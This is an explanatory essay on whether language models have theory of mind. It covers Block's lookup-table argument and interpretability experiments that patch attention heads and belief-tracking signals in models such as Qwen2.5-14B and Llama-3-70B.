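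### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives the best-known argument that it matters how a system reaches its answers. Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

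In Block's thought experiment, a judge types a sentence, and a machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it. The machine picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It could chat sensibly for an hour about anything, including where Sally will look for her marble. But Block thinks it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

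One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, remarks that Turing made in 1952 suggest the practical answer that such a machine would need too much storage and take years to reply.

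These answers are compatible. Block's machine shows that sensible conversation doesn't guarantee intelligence, but in practice a long, varied conversation is still good evidence of it, because no real machine could store replies to everything a person might say. A model might pass a false-belief test, however, by memorizing one pattern for one type of story, so Block's worry is much more realistic for narrow tests than for open conversation.

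Another reply to Block is that we judge other people by what they say and do, without examining their brains. Turing (1950) described a "polite convention that everyone thinks". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he wanted us to concede only that we might have as much reason to attribute thought to machines as to other people. He also observed that any mechanical method tends to seem "rather base" once someone has described it. Any explanation of how a model works will describe a mechanism, so it may seem base for that reason alone.

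But behaviour isn't all we know about other people, which is part of why Ullman judges children and models differently.

Block accepts that a process different from ours can still be intelligent. Suppose we met Martians, traded with them and enjoyed their films, and psychologists then discovered that their minds worked very differently from ours. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. He objects only to certain processes, such as repeating what somebody else thought up. He suggests that his machine lacks a "richness" of processing that may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he admits that he can't say much more about it.

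This leaves room for a standard between the two that Hu and colleagues describe. A model wouldn't have to compute as people do, but it would have to do more than retrieve stored answers. To apply this standard, researchers have to find out how the model produces its answers.

### Swapping one part between two stories

A model's explanation of its answer doesn't reliably show how it reached it, so researchers examine the model's internal activity. Even if they can read a belief off that activity, the model might never use that information, so they change one part of the activity at a time and see whether the answer changes.

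Sahin and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which processes text in 48 layers. Each layer has 40 attention heads, components that collect information from earlier words and pass it on, for a total of 1,920. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. When she is out of sight, Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In a matched story, she watches him move it. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck. The experiment works as follows:

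1. Run the model on one story and record what a single head puts out at the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model on the other story, but replace that head's output with the recording.
3. Measure how far the swap moves the model towards the answer it should give if the head carries the information in question.
4. Repeat this for every head, with well over a hundred pairs of prompts for each comparison.

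Before a model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit. A lead of one logit makes a word about 2.7 times as likely as its rival. The effect of a swap is

effect = (expected answer − correct answer, after the swap) − (expected answer − correct answer, before it)

For example, if the correct answer leads by 2 logits before the swap and by 0.5 after it, the effect is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

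The pairs are designed to isolate one piece of information. Suppose that in the story under test, the truck moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane without Alice seeing. In the story that supplies the recording, it moves from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue while she watches. She would go to Elm Avenue in both, so swapping in the recording of a head that carries only the answer should change nothing. But if the head carries the information that Alice knows where the truck is now, the swap should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is the wrong answer to both stories.

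The heads that had this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. For other pairs, which kept Alice's knowledge the same but changed the answer, the heads that mattered were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The model seems to detect whether the belief is out of date and then retrieve the right location. When Sahin and colleagues changed both Alice's knowledge and the answer at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (a correlation of 0.98).

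### Is an old photograph like a false belief?

A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue still shows it there after it has left. Like Alice's belief, the photograph no longer matches the world, but it has no mind. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik compared how preschoolers reason about outdated photographs and false beliefs. If a model uses the same parts to answer questions about the photograph and about Alice's belief, those parts can't be only for understanding minds.

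Sahin and colleagues added a third case from the programming language Python. The instruction `b = a` gives the same list two names, so a change to `a` shows up in `b`, whereas `b = a.copy()` creates a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes.

| Task | Out of date | Up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice leaves before the truck moves | Alice watches it move | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
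| Photograph | Taken before the truck moves | Taken afterwards | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
| Python | b is a copy of a | b is another name for a | What is b[1]? |

The pattern of effects across the 1,920 heads was similar in all three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and Python, 0.85 between photographs and Python, and 0.76 between belief and photographs.

Heads can matter in two tasks without having the same function in both, so Sahin and colleagues also tested whether a signal from one task affects answers in another. They measured how the average output of 22 of the belief heads differed between old and up-to-date photographs, then added that difference to the heads' output while the model processed a story about beliefs. This shifted the model's answers by 23.2 logits more than a random change of the same size did. A difference taken from belief stories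 shifted them by 20.9, and one taken from Python by 15.6.

The transfer was weaker in the other direction. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions, and 36% of the Python signal's effect on Python questions. The tasks therefore seem to share only part of a signal.

The signal doesn't fully control the answer either. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues removed the difference between false and true beliefs just before the layers that retrieve the answer. The attention heads in those layers then attended more to the truck's current location than to its old one, but the model switched its answer in only 5% of false-belief stories. When they added the difference to true-belief stories, the model answered with the old location 31% of the time.

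In the stories, the out-of-date place is always mentioned first, so the heads might encode which place came first rather than which is out of date. The Python programs separate these possibilities, and in them the heads' output depended much more on whether b was a copy than on where the answer appeared in the text.

### Do people have something special for minds?

Sahin and colleagues summarize brain imaging research showing that a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also reflects what somebody believes, whether or not the belief is true. Researchers usually interpret these findings as suggesting that people have a system specialized for reasoning about mental states, but this isn't entirely settled. In 2011, Alicia Callejas and colleagues asked whether the photograph comparison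 tests theory of mind or working memory.

The studies of people and of Qwen look for different things, so they don't show that people have a special system for beliefs and Qwen doesn't. When researchers compare brain activity for beliefs with activity for photographs, whatever the two have in common cancels out. The correlations in Qwen measure that kind of overlap. People may also rely on a general mechanism for keeping track of outdated information, and Qwen may have some parts that it uses only for beliefs.

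A correlation of 0.76 leaves room for such parts, but the number of heads with a statistically significant effect in each task isn't consistent evidence for them. Qwen had 49 in the belief task and only 19 in the photograph task, while Gemma-2-27B, the other model that Sahin and colleagues examined, had 38 and 47.

### How does a model keep belief and reality apart?

The story about Alice involves only one person's belief. If two people know different things, a model also has to keep track of who knows what.

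Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied belief tracking mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model seems to tag each person, container and drink by order of appearance. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, it first finds the matching drink's tag, "second", and then retrieves the word "coffee".

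The evidence comes from another swap. In one story the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and in the other it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When Prakash and colleagues copied activity from the middle layers of the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "beer". Beer was the first drink in the coffee story, so the copied activity must have carried "the first drink" and not the word "tea". The same swap in later layers did produce "tea". Memorizing which words go together would not explain these results.

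Steele, Wen and Han (July 2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined a simpler text: "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". They used a search procedure to find a small part of the model's activity that controls the answer when copied from one text to another.

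They first searched at the word for the color. A slice that controlled answers about Anna's belief had 87% to 95% as much control over answers about reality, so this part of the model stores a color without marking it as believed or real. (A separate classifier could tell perfectly, from the full activity at that word, whether the color came from the belief or the reality sentence. The information was there, but the slice that set the answer didn't depend on it.)

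The separation appeared at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues copied a slice from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different color. If the slice had carried a color, the model would have answered with that color. Instead, the model's answer changed every time from the cup's true color to the color Anna believed it was, so the slice controlled which of two ways the model read the story.

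A second switch worked in the opposite direction, and neither could do much of what the other did. Removing the belief switch from OLMo-2-7B cut the model's accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random slice of the same size made almost no difference. The main results held in three families of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of Steele and colleagues' stories don't state what a character believes. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about her belief changed roughly 99% of the time. The model also stored the beliefs it had to infer largely in the same place as beliefs stated in the text.

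In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han found that a switch trained on one kind of unreal context also worked on others. For example, a cup can be red in reality but green in a painting, a dream, the past or somebody's belief. The models treated belief much like the other contexts, which agrees with the results on photographs and Python. But the companion paper used models with about 3 billion parameters, and in the main study models of that size couldn't reliably work out what Carol believes. The companion paper is therefore better evidence about how models store stated beliefs than about how they infer unstated ones.

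### What does a general mechanism amount to?

If Qwen had only memorized stories like Sally and Anne's, the parts of the model it uses for those stories should play little role in processing Python code. Sahin and colleagues grant that a very abstract template could still explain their results, but it would have to cover Python lists as well as stories about food trucks. By Block's standard, this breadth counts in the model's favor, because applying one principle to different cases is closer to the richness he had in mind than to looking up an answer.

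They also didn't find a faculty for understanding minds, although they haven't ruled one out. If theory of mind is part of common sense, this may be what we should expect. Alice's belief, an old map and a printed timetable are all records that nobody has updated. A sensible person uses much the same idea to see that Alice will go to the wrong street, that the map shows a road that has since closed, and that the timetable can't include this morning's cancellation.

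But a belief, unlike a photograph or timetable, can change when the person who holds it learns something new. Alice can revise hers if she sees the truck, hears about it or notices tire tracks. A mechanism that marks a belief as out of date doesn't explain how the model works out whether it is. Models may go wrong at this step on the transparent bag task, since Steele and colleagues' models did well when the text stated who saw what, and GPT-4 did well once the text stated that Anna recognized the ice cream.

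Researchers could test this by running the swaps on transparent-container stories. If the "out of date" signal appears even though the character can see the contents, the model has failed to infer that the character knows what is inside. If the signal is absent and the answer is still wrong, the error comes from a later step.

If the parts of a model that keep track of a copied list can also handle much of the false-belief test, then passing the test requires less understanding of people than is usually assumed. Bloom and German objected that the test demands too many other abilities, but these findings raise the possibility that those abilities may be nearly all a model needs to pass.

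All of this evidence comes from simple texts. Sahin and colleagues used three story outlines, and Steele and colleagues used short sentences about a few colors. Prakash and colleagues analyzed only stories on which the model had answered correctly, and they told the model outright who could observe whom. The experiments therefore explain successes better than failures, and none of them covers desires, persuasion or long conversations.

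Most of the models were also small. Prakash and colleagues confirmed some of their results in a model with 405 billion parameters, but Sahin and colleagues ran the Python comparison and the signal transfers only in Qwen. Outside researchers can't do such experiments on the strongest closed models, because the experiments require access to the parameters. Reasoning models would also be harder to study this way, since they work out part of the answer in the text they write before giving it.

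The same finding can support opposite verdicts, so larger models and harder stories wouldn't settle the question alone. Someone who requires only that a model give the answers people give won't care which heads produced them. Someone who requires the human method could count the shared heads against Qwen, or could reply that people probably have such shared parts too. Researchers therefore need to say what would count as theory of mind before they look inside a model. For instance, a sceptic could agree to accept a mechanism that keeps working when characters learn things in unfamiliar ways, and an enthusiast could agree to give up the claim if the mechanism responds only to word order.
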